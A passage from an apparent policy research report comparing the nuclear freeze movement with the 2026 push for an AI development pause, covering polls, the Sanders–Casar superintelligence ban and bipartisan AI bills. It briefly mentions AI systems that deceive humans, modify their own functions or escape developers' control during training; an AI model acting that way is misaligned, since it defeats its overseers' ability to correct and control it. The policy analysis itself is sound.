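| Constitutional amendment against abortion | 1980 | Not won by 2026 | 46 so far |

The quicker gains either had broad public support, like Medicare, or needed only one period of control by the allied party, as in Michigan. Time alone did not bring the other goals closer. Section 14(b) is still law, although Democrats have held the House, the Senate and the presidency together for a total of 22 years since 1949.

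Even the Christian Right's 42-year wait could easily have been longer. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, died in September 2020, and the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as her replacement eight days before Trump lost the election. If Ginsburg had lived another five months, Joe Biden would have filled the seat. Chief Justice John Roberts was willing to uphold the Mississippi law at issue in *Dobbs* but not to overrule *Roe* entirely, so without Barrett there would probably have been only four votes to overrule it.

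## The nuclear freeze: a demand to halt a technology that Democrats adopted

In the early 1980s a mass movement demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Most Americans agreed, the House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, and the Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform. The two countries never negotiated a freeze. The movement probably helped turn President Reagan toward arms control, but the first signs of that influence appeared two years before the platform.

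### From a four-page proposal to a million marchers

The idea for the freeze came from Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher in Massachusetts. Several peace groups already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in December 1979 Forsberg urged them to demand a halt by both superpowers instead, because most Americans would then agree with them. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would preserve the balance and open the way to deep cuts.

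Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned a four-year campaign that would win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general public, and enter electoral politics last. Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980 without waiting for those steps, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Reagan carried 33 communities in the area that day, and 30 of them also voted for the freeze, according to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

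Reagan's arms buildup, and his officials' talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war, then frightened many people into joining the movement. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York's Central Park, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That fall, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, Washington, DC, and 37 cities and counties. It lost only in Arizona and three localities. Roach and Tullos (1983), in *The Freeze Down South*, put the total at more than 11 million votes in favor. They say the South hardly took part because its election laws made popular referendums difficult and many southerners worked for the military or its contractors.

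### What Congress changed

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on March 10, 1982. The movement's leaders had wanted several more years to organize in congressional districts first. David Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, writes that the campaign had little choice but to go along with the senators.

Opponents of the freeze soon had their own version, which Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed and Reagan endorsed. It would begin only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. A White House aide had recommended this approach, arguing that the administration could not co-opt the movement without adopting "freeze language." In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) concluded that the argument had become less about the freeze itself than about whether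 to freeze or reduce first.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Republicans controlled, voted 12 to 5 in June for a resolution that praised Reagan's negotiating plan and did not mention a freeze. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28 to 8 for an immediate freeze. But on August 5 the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace that resolution with one calling for reductions first and a freeze afterward, then passed the new version 273 to 125. Democrats held about 240 seats, so dozens of them must have opposed the immediate freeze or missed the vote.

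Democrats gained 26 House seats in November 1982 and tried again to pass a freeze resolution. In March 1983 they defeated two weakening amendments, 215 to 209 and 226 to 195. After more amendments and over 40 hours of debate across seven weeks, the House passed the resolution on May 4, 278 to 149. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory.

Voteview (1983), a database of congressional votes, summarizes the final text, which differed from Forsberg's proposal in several ways:

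| Subject | Forsberg's proposal | The House resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Both sides stop now | Negotiators pursue an "immediate" freeze but also decide "when and how" |
| New weapons before an agreement | None | The United States may keep modernizing and deploying |
| New weapons after an agreement | None | Each side may replace old weapons one for one with the same type |
| Submarines | Covered if they carry nuclear weapons | Exempt, though their missiles are not |

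Another amendment, by the Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, passed 221 to 203. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* explains that the amendment would cancel any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution was also non-binding.

Forsberg's freeze was mutual, so it would never have bound the United States before the Soviets agreed. Stating that modernization could continue until then was consistent with her original idea, but it meant that nobody could use the resolution to argue against a new weapon. The Levitas amendment did more damage by making the freeze depend on a second, harder agreement. In a statement the next day, published by the Reagan Library (1983), the president welcomed that amendment and called the resolution "greatly improved," though he still opposed it.

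The Senate never passed a freeze. On October 31, 1983, Kennedy tried to attach one to a bill on the national debt, and senators voted 58 to 40 to set it aside. Republicans had 55 seats, so at least three Democrats voted against Kennedy.

### The same members and the MX missile

The MX was a new missile that could carry ten nuclear warheads to separate targets. A freeze would have stopped it, so votes on its funding are a good test of how much the resolution meant to the members who supported it.

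| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 1982 | House removes $988 million for building the MX | 245–176 |
| May 4, 1983 | House passes the freeze resolution | 278–149 |
| May 24, 1983 | House releases money for the MX | 239–186 |
| July 20, 1983 | House rejects cutting MX production | 207–220 |
| November 1, 1983 | House rejects cutting $2.2 billion for the MX | 208–217 |
| November 7, 1983 | Senate rejects cutting MX money | 37–56 |

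The freeze received 278 votes in the House, and within three weeks the MX missile received 239. At least 82 of the 435 members, about three in ten of the freeze's supporters, therefore voted for both. Many southern Democrats backed the missile. The tables in Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* list most of Tennessee's Democrats, including Al Gore, among the missile's supporters.

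The House voted against the MX missile in December 1982, four months after rejecting an immediate freeze. The next House had more Democrats and passed the freeze, yet it voted for the MX. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* linked the December vote to the recent elections and the freeze movement. Many members also disliked the administration's plan for where to put the missiles. In April 1983 a presidential commission proposed putting them in existing silos, building a smaller missile and taking a new approach to arms control, which gave members a reason to change their votes.

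Gore and a few other House Democrats offered votes for the MX missile in return for a more flexible position in the arms talks. Press clippings from the Reagan Library (1983) describe a letter in which eighteen Republican senators told Reagan they would support testing the missile only if he revised his position. That October he adopted a version of their proposal to retire more old warheads than the United States added. These members can fairly say their votes won a concession, though not a freeze.

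With a firm House majority, Democrats could have blocked funding for the MX missile without the Senate or the president, because both chambers have to approve spending. In November, opponents of the missile would have won the vote if five members had changed sides.

### The movement's four gains

The freeze movement gained little money from the Democratic Party. Its biggest recorded expense, about $2 million for advertising in the 1982 California referendum, came before the Democrats adopted the freeze. A wealthy businessman, Harold Willens, provided much of the financing, and some activists complained that the money could have built local groups. In 1984 the movement's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan, so its resources went to help the party.

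Most of the growth in **organization** also came before the Democrats adopted the freeze. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. It later gained the support of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation and one of the Democrats' most important allies. The federation had declined to endorse the California referendum but called for a freeze in October 1983. Endorsements from city councils and state legislatures also kept rising that year, though these were easier to win than new activists.

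Support for the freeze seldom decided how people voted. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor. All the major Democratic presidential candidates endorsed it, including Walter Mondale, the nominee, who then won about 41 percent of the vote. If opinion had not changed, at least 31 percent of voters supported the freeze and still voted for someone else. Similarly, California voters passed the freeze with 52 percent in 1982 and elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the Senate.

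In the House, votes for the freeze rose from 202 in August 1982 to 278 nine months later. Part of the increase came from the new Democratic members, but the text had also become easier to support.

The movement did best on **legislative priority**. The House gave the freeze one of the longest debates in its history, though few members had heard of the demand three years earlier. But the leaders used the time on a resolution that would have changed nothing even if the Senate had passed it and Reagan had signed it.

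The Democrats adopted the freeze only in part, judged by their platform, leaders, coalition and votes. Their platform promised to negotiate a freeze and to end production of the MX missile. Mondale supported the freeze but did not make arms control a defining issue of the campaign. Many Democrats in Congress voted for new weapons. Senator Alan Cranston of California, a presidential candidate who courted the movement, kept voting for the B-1 bomber, as It's About Times' *Senator Alan Cranston* (1983) complained.

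### After 1984

Maar concludes that the movement lost its message by tying its future to politicians who could back the freeze one week and the MX missile the next. Events in 1983 also hurt the movement. In March, during the House debate, Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield, which let him claim he had his own way to end the nuclear threat. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made an agreement with Moscow harder to defend. News coverage of the movement fell quickly after that year.

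The decline therefore began before Mondale lost. Cortright, a former leader of the antinuclear group SANE, thinks Maar exaggerates the damage from the election. SANE's membership kept growing after 1984, and a separate campaign against the MX missile helped cut the planned number from 200 to 50. In 1987 SANE merged with the Freeze campaign. The combined group, now called Peace Action, has about 100,000 members, a fraction of the size of the movement that collected 2.3 million signatures in 1982.

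At the movement's 1985 conference, activists proposed a more practical strategy, a "quick freeze" in which Congress would stop funding particular steps in weapons development, and they concentrated on nuclear tests. In 1992 Congress passed a temporary ban on testing, with Hatfield as a main sponsor, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September of that year. The law achieved one of Forsberg's three aims twelve years after her proposal. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, removing the main argument for testing.

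Unlike the movement against the Iraq war, the freeze movement shrank while the Democrats were still out of the White House. David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that antinuclear movements fade when the government seems able to manage the danger, even if it has not met their demands. This may explain the decline, since by 1984 Reagan was speaking of compromise with the Soviets and marching probably seemed less urgent.

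### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

Meyer's earlier article, *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), gives a broader explanation of what happened to the freeze. American government offers protesters many ways to work within the system, such as hearings, referendums and sympathetic members of Congress. Each draws some protesters into routine politics and divides the movement. The resolution's history supports this view well. Friendly legislators chose the timing, accepted the amendments and then claimed credit for a text that left the arms buildup alone. But the movement might have faded just as fast without them, and there is no similar movement that stayed out of Congress to compare it with.

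Wittner emphasizes the administration's reaction. Robert McFarlane, who had been Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that officials had considered the freeze a threat to congressional support for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. In April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the fall of 1983, according to Secretary of State George Shultz's memoirs, Reagan said he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if "arms control remains an issue."

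Maar also cites White House memos from 1982 that warn of the movement's strength and discuss how to weaken it. In one, an official suggested working through the media because it would be difficult to neutralize the movement completely. In another, an unnamed writer proposed using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who had condemned the arms race. In *Peace through strength*, Peterson (2011) describes a wider effort to use abortion and school prayer to separate conservative Christians from the rest of the coalition. The effort was needed because evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one, according to a Gallup poll.

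This evidence is strong on Reagan's rhetoric but weaker on his policy. The memos mostly concern how to beat the freeze, which officials could do by changing how the president spoke. In May 1981, before the American movement was large, Reagan had also agreed to negotiate over missiles in Europe, partly because of protests in West Germany and other allied countries. That November he proposed that both sides give up all their medium-range missiles there, and the treaty he signed in 1987 did roughly that.

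Some historians give the credit to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. This would explain why he went further than most of his advisers wanted, but not why he waited until 1982 to express it so publicly. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was at least as important. He said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements into his thinking, so Western protesters may have influenced the treaties partly through him.

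Meyer believes the movement had some influence too. He argues that leaders rarely admit to giving in to protest, so researchers should look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest. By that test, the movement probably helped change Reagan's language and helped lead Congress to press him to revise his negotiating position. Its contribution to the treaties is much less certain.

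The Democrats' contribution is even harder to judge. McFarlane's worry about the 1984 election suggests that Reagan took the movement more seriously because a rival party could use it. But Reagan's language changed when the resolution was new and had a prominent Republican sponsor, and most of the Senate pressure that led him to revise his position came from Republicans.

### How good a precedent it is

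The freeze resembles any demand to halt a dangerous technology that a rival country is also developing. Its supporters feared a catastrophe that had not yet happened, and they had to answer the charge that stopping would help the rival and show that each side could detect cheating. Lowenthal and Freedman thought that monitors could watch deployment and full missile tests fairly easily, but would have much more trouble with production and component tests. Powerful interests also stood to lose, since a freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion that the administration wanted for strategic forces in the 1983 budget. Like many such demands, the freeze had broad public support but did not decide many votes.

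The freeze also differed from most demands to halt a technology in other ways. Governments were the only buyers of nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop a program by refusing to fund it. Stopping a technology that private companies develop with their own money would take a law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. The two countries that held nearly all the weapons already had enough to deter an attack. A freeze would have left them with that protection, whereas halting a technology at an earlier stage means giving up benefits that nobody has yet had. The public had also known since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 what a nuclear weapon could do.

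Congress could not have frozen the Soviet arsenal even if it had wanted to. Only a president could negotiate a freeze with the Soviets, and a treaty would then have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A demand that one country could carry out alone would depend less on who was president, but its opponents would have a stronger case that the rival country would pull ahead.

The parties were also much less divided then than they are now. The freeze received 278 votes in 1983, more than the number of Democratic seats, so some Republicans must have voted for it. Meyer warns that support from one party today would probably produce automatic opposition from the other.

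## How far the US parties had taken up AI and a pause by December 2026

By December 2026 neither major party owned AI as an issue, and neither had adopted the demand for a pause. Polls that year gave conflicting results on which party voters trusted more on AI. A few Democrats in Congress had called for a pause, but the party's leaders, who were about to take control of both chambers, planned to start with electricity prices, safety testing and the legal liability of AI companies. President Trump opposed mandatory rules.

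### Which party voters trusted on AI

At least five national pollsters asked in 2026 which party would handle AI better:

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February 27–March 3 | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News | April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena | published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac | published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
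| Navigator | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The last column varies so much mainly because the questions differed. In the NBC poll, 33 percent said both parties were inadequate on AI and 24 percent saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Almost nobody was undecided in the Fox poll, so its interviewers probably offered only the two parties. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) counts people as seeing no difference only if they volunteered that answer. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling group, compares trust in Democrats with trust in "Trump and Republicans," so opinions about the president may have affected the answers. The table therefore can't show whether either party gained ground between March and October.

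Three of the five results were close to a tie. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that the Democrats' lead in the Fox poll was within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the same about the Republicans' lead in the Siena poll. The gap in the NBC poll was one point.

Quinnipiac found the largest lead, 13 points for the Democrats. But Democrats also led on the six other issues in that poll, by an average of 11 points. Subtracting their average margin across all seven issues (11.3 points) corrects for the party's general popularity:

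| Issue | Democratic margin | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | +24 | +13 |
| Cost of living | +13 | +2 |
| Artificial intelligence | +13 | +2 |
| Corruption in government | +12 | +1 |
| International conflicts | +8 | −3 |
| The economy | +6 | −5 |
| Immigration | +3 | −8 |

An adjusted margin of two points is too small to distinguish from zero. Voters in the same poll preferred a Democratic House by 12 points, so the Democrats' lead on AI was about what their general popularity would predict. Only health care, which Democrats have owned for decades, stood out.

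In the Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Democrats trailed. They led by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit. Their average margin across these five issues was +6, so their adjusted margin on AI was −8. Taken alone, this poll would suggest that AI was a relative strength for Republicans.

The two polls came out two weeks apart, and between them President Trump attacked attempts to control AI in a speech to the United Nations. Some voters may have reacted to the speech, but differences in wording, samples and the issues each pollster included could also explain much of the gap. Two polls are not enough to separate these causes.

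The share of people who picked neither party is better evidence that voters had not made up their minds. In the Quinnipiac poll, which used the same wording for every issue, 29 percent named neither party on AI, compared with 9 to 22 percent on the other issues. Navigator found 44 percent on AI, 26 percent on jobs and the economy, and 20 percent on immigration. In the Navigator poll, 52 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI but only 32 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, so many of those who disapproved did not favor the Democrats.

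Opinions of AI itself were also changing quickly. In Navigator's September survey, 47 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 48 percent unfavorably. A month later the split was 54 to 39. Part of that change may be sampling error, but people who are still deciding whether they like AI will find it hard to form a lasting belief about which party handles it well. Rothschild adds that both parties kept shifting their positions, which made it hard for voters to know what either one planned to do.

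Democrats had a raw lead in some polls and Republicans had an adjusted lead in one, but neither lead lasted from one poll to the next, let alone for the several years that ownership requires. Pollsters also asked only about competence, so the results don't show which party people associate with AI.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, made the clearest demand in Congress for a pause. He began in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a moratorium on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." In August he asked the heads of AI companies to stop building machines that people can't control.

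On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on September 23.

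The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty," as Sanders and Casar call it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The term usually means dissolving the company.

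The temporary part closely matches the pause demand. The permanent part goes further, covering any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. If it does, the ban could apply to a product already in use.

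The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Still, a member of Congress who wants a temporary pause might hesitate to sponsor a bill with such a broad permanent ban, so the number of sponsors probably understates support for a pause alone.

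Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had few backers in Congress. It had not yet been given a number when they unveiled it, and Roll Call named no other sponsors. By comparison, 102 House Democrats endorsed the Green New Deal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The two sponsors were still promoting it on December 1, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). By then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed his own legislation to slow AI development, but AI safety experts objected that it would still allow dangerous progress.

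Unlike the nuclear freeze, the bill would make American companies pause without waiting for a rival to agree. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements. Sanders argued that the United States could reach one with China, as Ronald Reagan had with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons.

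### Which Democrats supported a pause

In August, before the bill existed, Axios asked nearly 20 potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders' call to halt AI development. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that only one answered directly and none embraced the idea. About half didn't respond, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, California Governor Gavin Newsom and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg.

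Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing Sanders when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted the country to use any extra time to plan for its energy needs. Almost nobody else criticized Sanders, so the silence looks more like caution than opposition. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called it a strategic error for Democrats not to be the party "owning this."

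The subject became harder to avoid on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action but proposed very different things. Two days after Coxon's post, Common Dreams (2026) reported in *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a pause. El-Sayed won the seat in November.

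Two of the potential presidential candidates also acted on AI that month, though neither measure was a pause. Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Progressives wanted candidates to go further. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders saying they had "got to start talking about it now."

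The day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1." *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that voters in many places also rejected data centers in that election, but largely because of electricity bills, noise and other local effects. Those votes are therefore weak evidence of support for a pause on AI development.

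Later in November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected the reactions of four senators, of whom only Sanders asked for a halt. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to act.

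On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went further than Kelly, Schatz or Van Hollen had. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. Her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights, according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026).

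Slotkin's support matters because it took the idea of a pause beyond the party's progressive wing. She is a moderate from a state that Trump won in 2024, and she presented a pause as a question of national security. Her committee would include both parties, although she told Popli that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." In *Now is the moment for action* (Slotkin, 2026), she asked for guardrails now, "Not in a year or two."

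When El-Sayed joins Slotkin in the Senate in January, both of Michigan's senators will have called for a pause. Sanders, Casar and Ansari have also called for one, bringing the total to at least five current or incoming members of Congress. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be a small share of the party's members there.

### What the incoming majority planned to do

Leaders' priorities are one of the four marks of a party home, along with the platform, allied groups and members' votes. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that after the election leading Democrats intended to protect consumers from electricity costs tied to data centers, require independent testing of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for harm. A pause was not among the priorities they described.

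Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, whom colleagues expected to become majority leader, listed energy costs among his priorities for 2027. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts planned the bills on testing and liability. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who hoped to chair the House Science Committee, wanted responsible regulation "while also fostering innovation." Democrats also planned to use their committees to investigate the companies, and Casar wanted AI executives to testify under oath.

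These proposals mostly regulate what companies do with AI after building it, while a pause would stop them from building the next system. A testing law could work like a pause if it required companies to stop development whenever a model failed. If it only required them to publish the result or delay the model's release, they could keep training more powerful models.

House Democrats had also set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy to develop a plan for the new majority. Its leaders were Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. In June, Lieu promised to give the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a framework by the end of the year. Lieu and Gottheimer had each sponsored an AI bill with Republicans, and neither bill would halt AI development.

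In September, Jeffries had not decided whether to create a special House committee on AI. Lieu had suggested one privately, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed one publicly. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support, although some members worried about losing authority to the committee. The committee would give AI a permanent place on the House's agenda, whatever its members thought about a pause.

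Not all senior Democrats felt much urgency. The top Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

The Democratic Party's current platform does not call for a pause. Parties write their platforms at presidential conventions, so this one dates from 2024 and the next is due in 2028.

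### Allied groups and votes

The pause also lacked the backing of a powerful group in the Democratic coalition. The endorsements that Sanders and Casar released with their bill came from experts and employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." These endorsers know the technology well, but they can't supply votes and volunteers as a union can.

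Democrats' established allies had been active on AI, but the question was whether states could enforce their own AI laws, not whether to pause development. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft law that would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI safety, opposed that provision. The House Democratic commission also rejected the draft, though Lieu said the commission was not speaking for the party's leaders. A group can oppose limits on state laws simply to protect rules on privacy or hiring, without committing itself to a pause.

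Some groups that take superintelligence seriously did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach." Steinhauser had earlier urged Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to reach an agreement that each side could verify.

The bill had not come to a vote by December 2026. Members' statements in favor of a pause are weak evidence of how they would vote, as supporters of the nuclear freeze learned when Congress voted on the MX missile.

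By December the Democratic Party had not adopted the pause demand by any of the four marks. The demand had a bill and the support of a few committed Democratic members, one of whom led the party's largest organized group of progressives in Congress. This was a stronger start than gay rights had in 1974, but far weaker than the freeze's position in Congress by the summer of 1982.

### The case for narrower rules

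Many Democrats preferred rules aimed at particular dangers. These have an obvious advantage in Congress, which is that some Republicans will sponsor them:

| Proposal | Sponsors and supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until safety rules exist |
| Kill-switch bill | Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to include an off switch that a person can activate |
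| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely |
| Draft national framework | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Regulate AI nationally and block state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Both parties, including Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Create an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI |

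All four bipartisan proposals would let companies keep developing AI, and the only proposal that would stop them has no Republican sponsor. The voluntary standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act would give the government much less power over companies than the Sanders–Casar bill would, as Common Dreams noted when both bills appeared on September 3.

Supporters of narrower rules can also argue that Congress can reduce the danger without stopping development. Independent examiners might find dangerous behavior before a company releases a model, and liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulation should be easy to pass because even the industry wanted it. Representative Ro Khanna of California, another potential presidential candidate, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which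 would avoid the objection that the United States was slowing down alone.

Sanders and Casar reply that these measures assume companies can control what they build. If a system could escape its developers' control during training, a test before release would come too late, and nobody could collect damages after a large enough disaster. Which side is right depends mostly on how dangerous the next generation of AI will be before anyone deploys it. Researchers inside the companies disagree about this. Some who spoke to Axios in November thought the problem had a technical fix, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

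The House also has a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but joining a caucus doesn't commit a member to any bill. The caucus is better evidence that AI had not yet divided Congress by party than that members of both parties supported a pause.

### Republicans and President Trump

Some Republicans wanted limits on AI too. In March, Senator Blackburn of Tennessee cosponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would also require the Energy Department to send Congress yearly recommendations for overseeing advanced AI. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position as a subcommittee chair might help the bill get a hearing, but the industry's opposition could still stop it. After Coxon's warning, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress on AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended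 the same September conference on AI as Sanders.

Republican candidates were more willing to restrict data centers. Mike Rogers, who lost to El-Sayed in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new ones, and Stacy Garrity, the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Limiting data centers could slow AI by restricting computing power, but companies could build elsewhere. A politician can also support limits to keep electricity cheap, without objecting to more advanced AI.

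Some of these members were far from supporting a pause. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill-switch bill, called for prudent policymaking on AI's risks but also wrote that "we need AI to flourish."

Republican leaders showed much less interest in limits. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centers in September and gave no sign of planning broader AI legislation. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he opposed "any form of preventing innovation" and wanted federal law to override what he considered bad local policies. The party's 2024 platform supported AI development and promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. By the four marks, the Republican Party was further from adopting a pause than the Democratic Party.

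Trump was the most prominent opponent of mandatory rules. At the United Nations in September he denounced what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whichever country won superintelligence would win overall. Soon afterward he hosted the heads of technology companies at a summit and argued that they should "self-regulate." This put him at odds even with some of those executives, because Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight.

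Trump was open to some government role in AI, however. In June he said he would talk to AI companies about the federal government owning part of them, an idea close to one of Sanders' other proposals. Cappelletti reported in September that AI safety would probably be central to Trump's talks with Xi at the White House. Trump could therefore agree to some limits with China while opposing a law that imposed them on American companies alone.

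## Whether a pause demand would gain what earlier causes gained

If Democrats adopted the pause demand, it would probably gain many votes in the House and a larger pool of volunteers, but little money. It would be unlikely to become law before 2029, because President Trump can veto a bill and Democrats are well short of the votes to override him. Most Americans were worried about AI in 2026, but very few ranked it as their top concern.

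### Money

Groups that allied their cause with a party have mostly funded its candidates and received little money back, apart from public spending on their programs. Groups with an interest in AI spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but none of the big spenders was asking for a pause.

Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Public First, founded months later to oppose it, wants binding safety rules. The first total below comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The second combines spending by Public First's Democratic arm, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The last row is what remains of the $44.4 million that Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts for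 all groups that wanted stricter rules.

| Network | Spent on 2026 races | Main funders |
|---|---|---|
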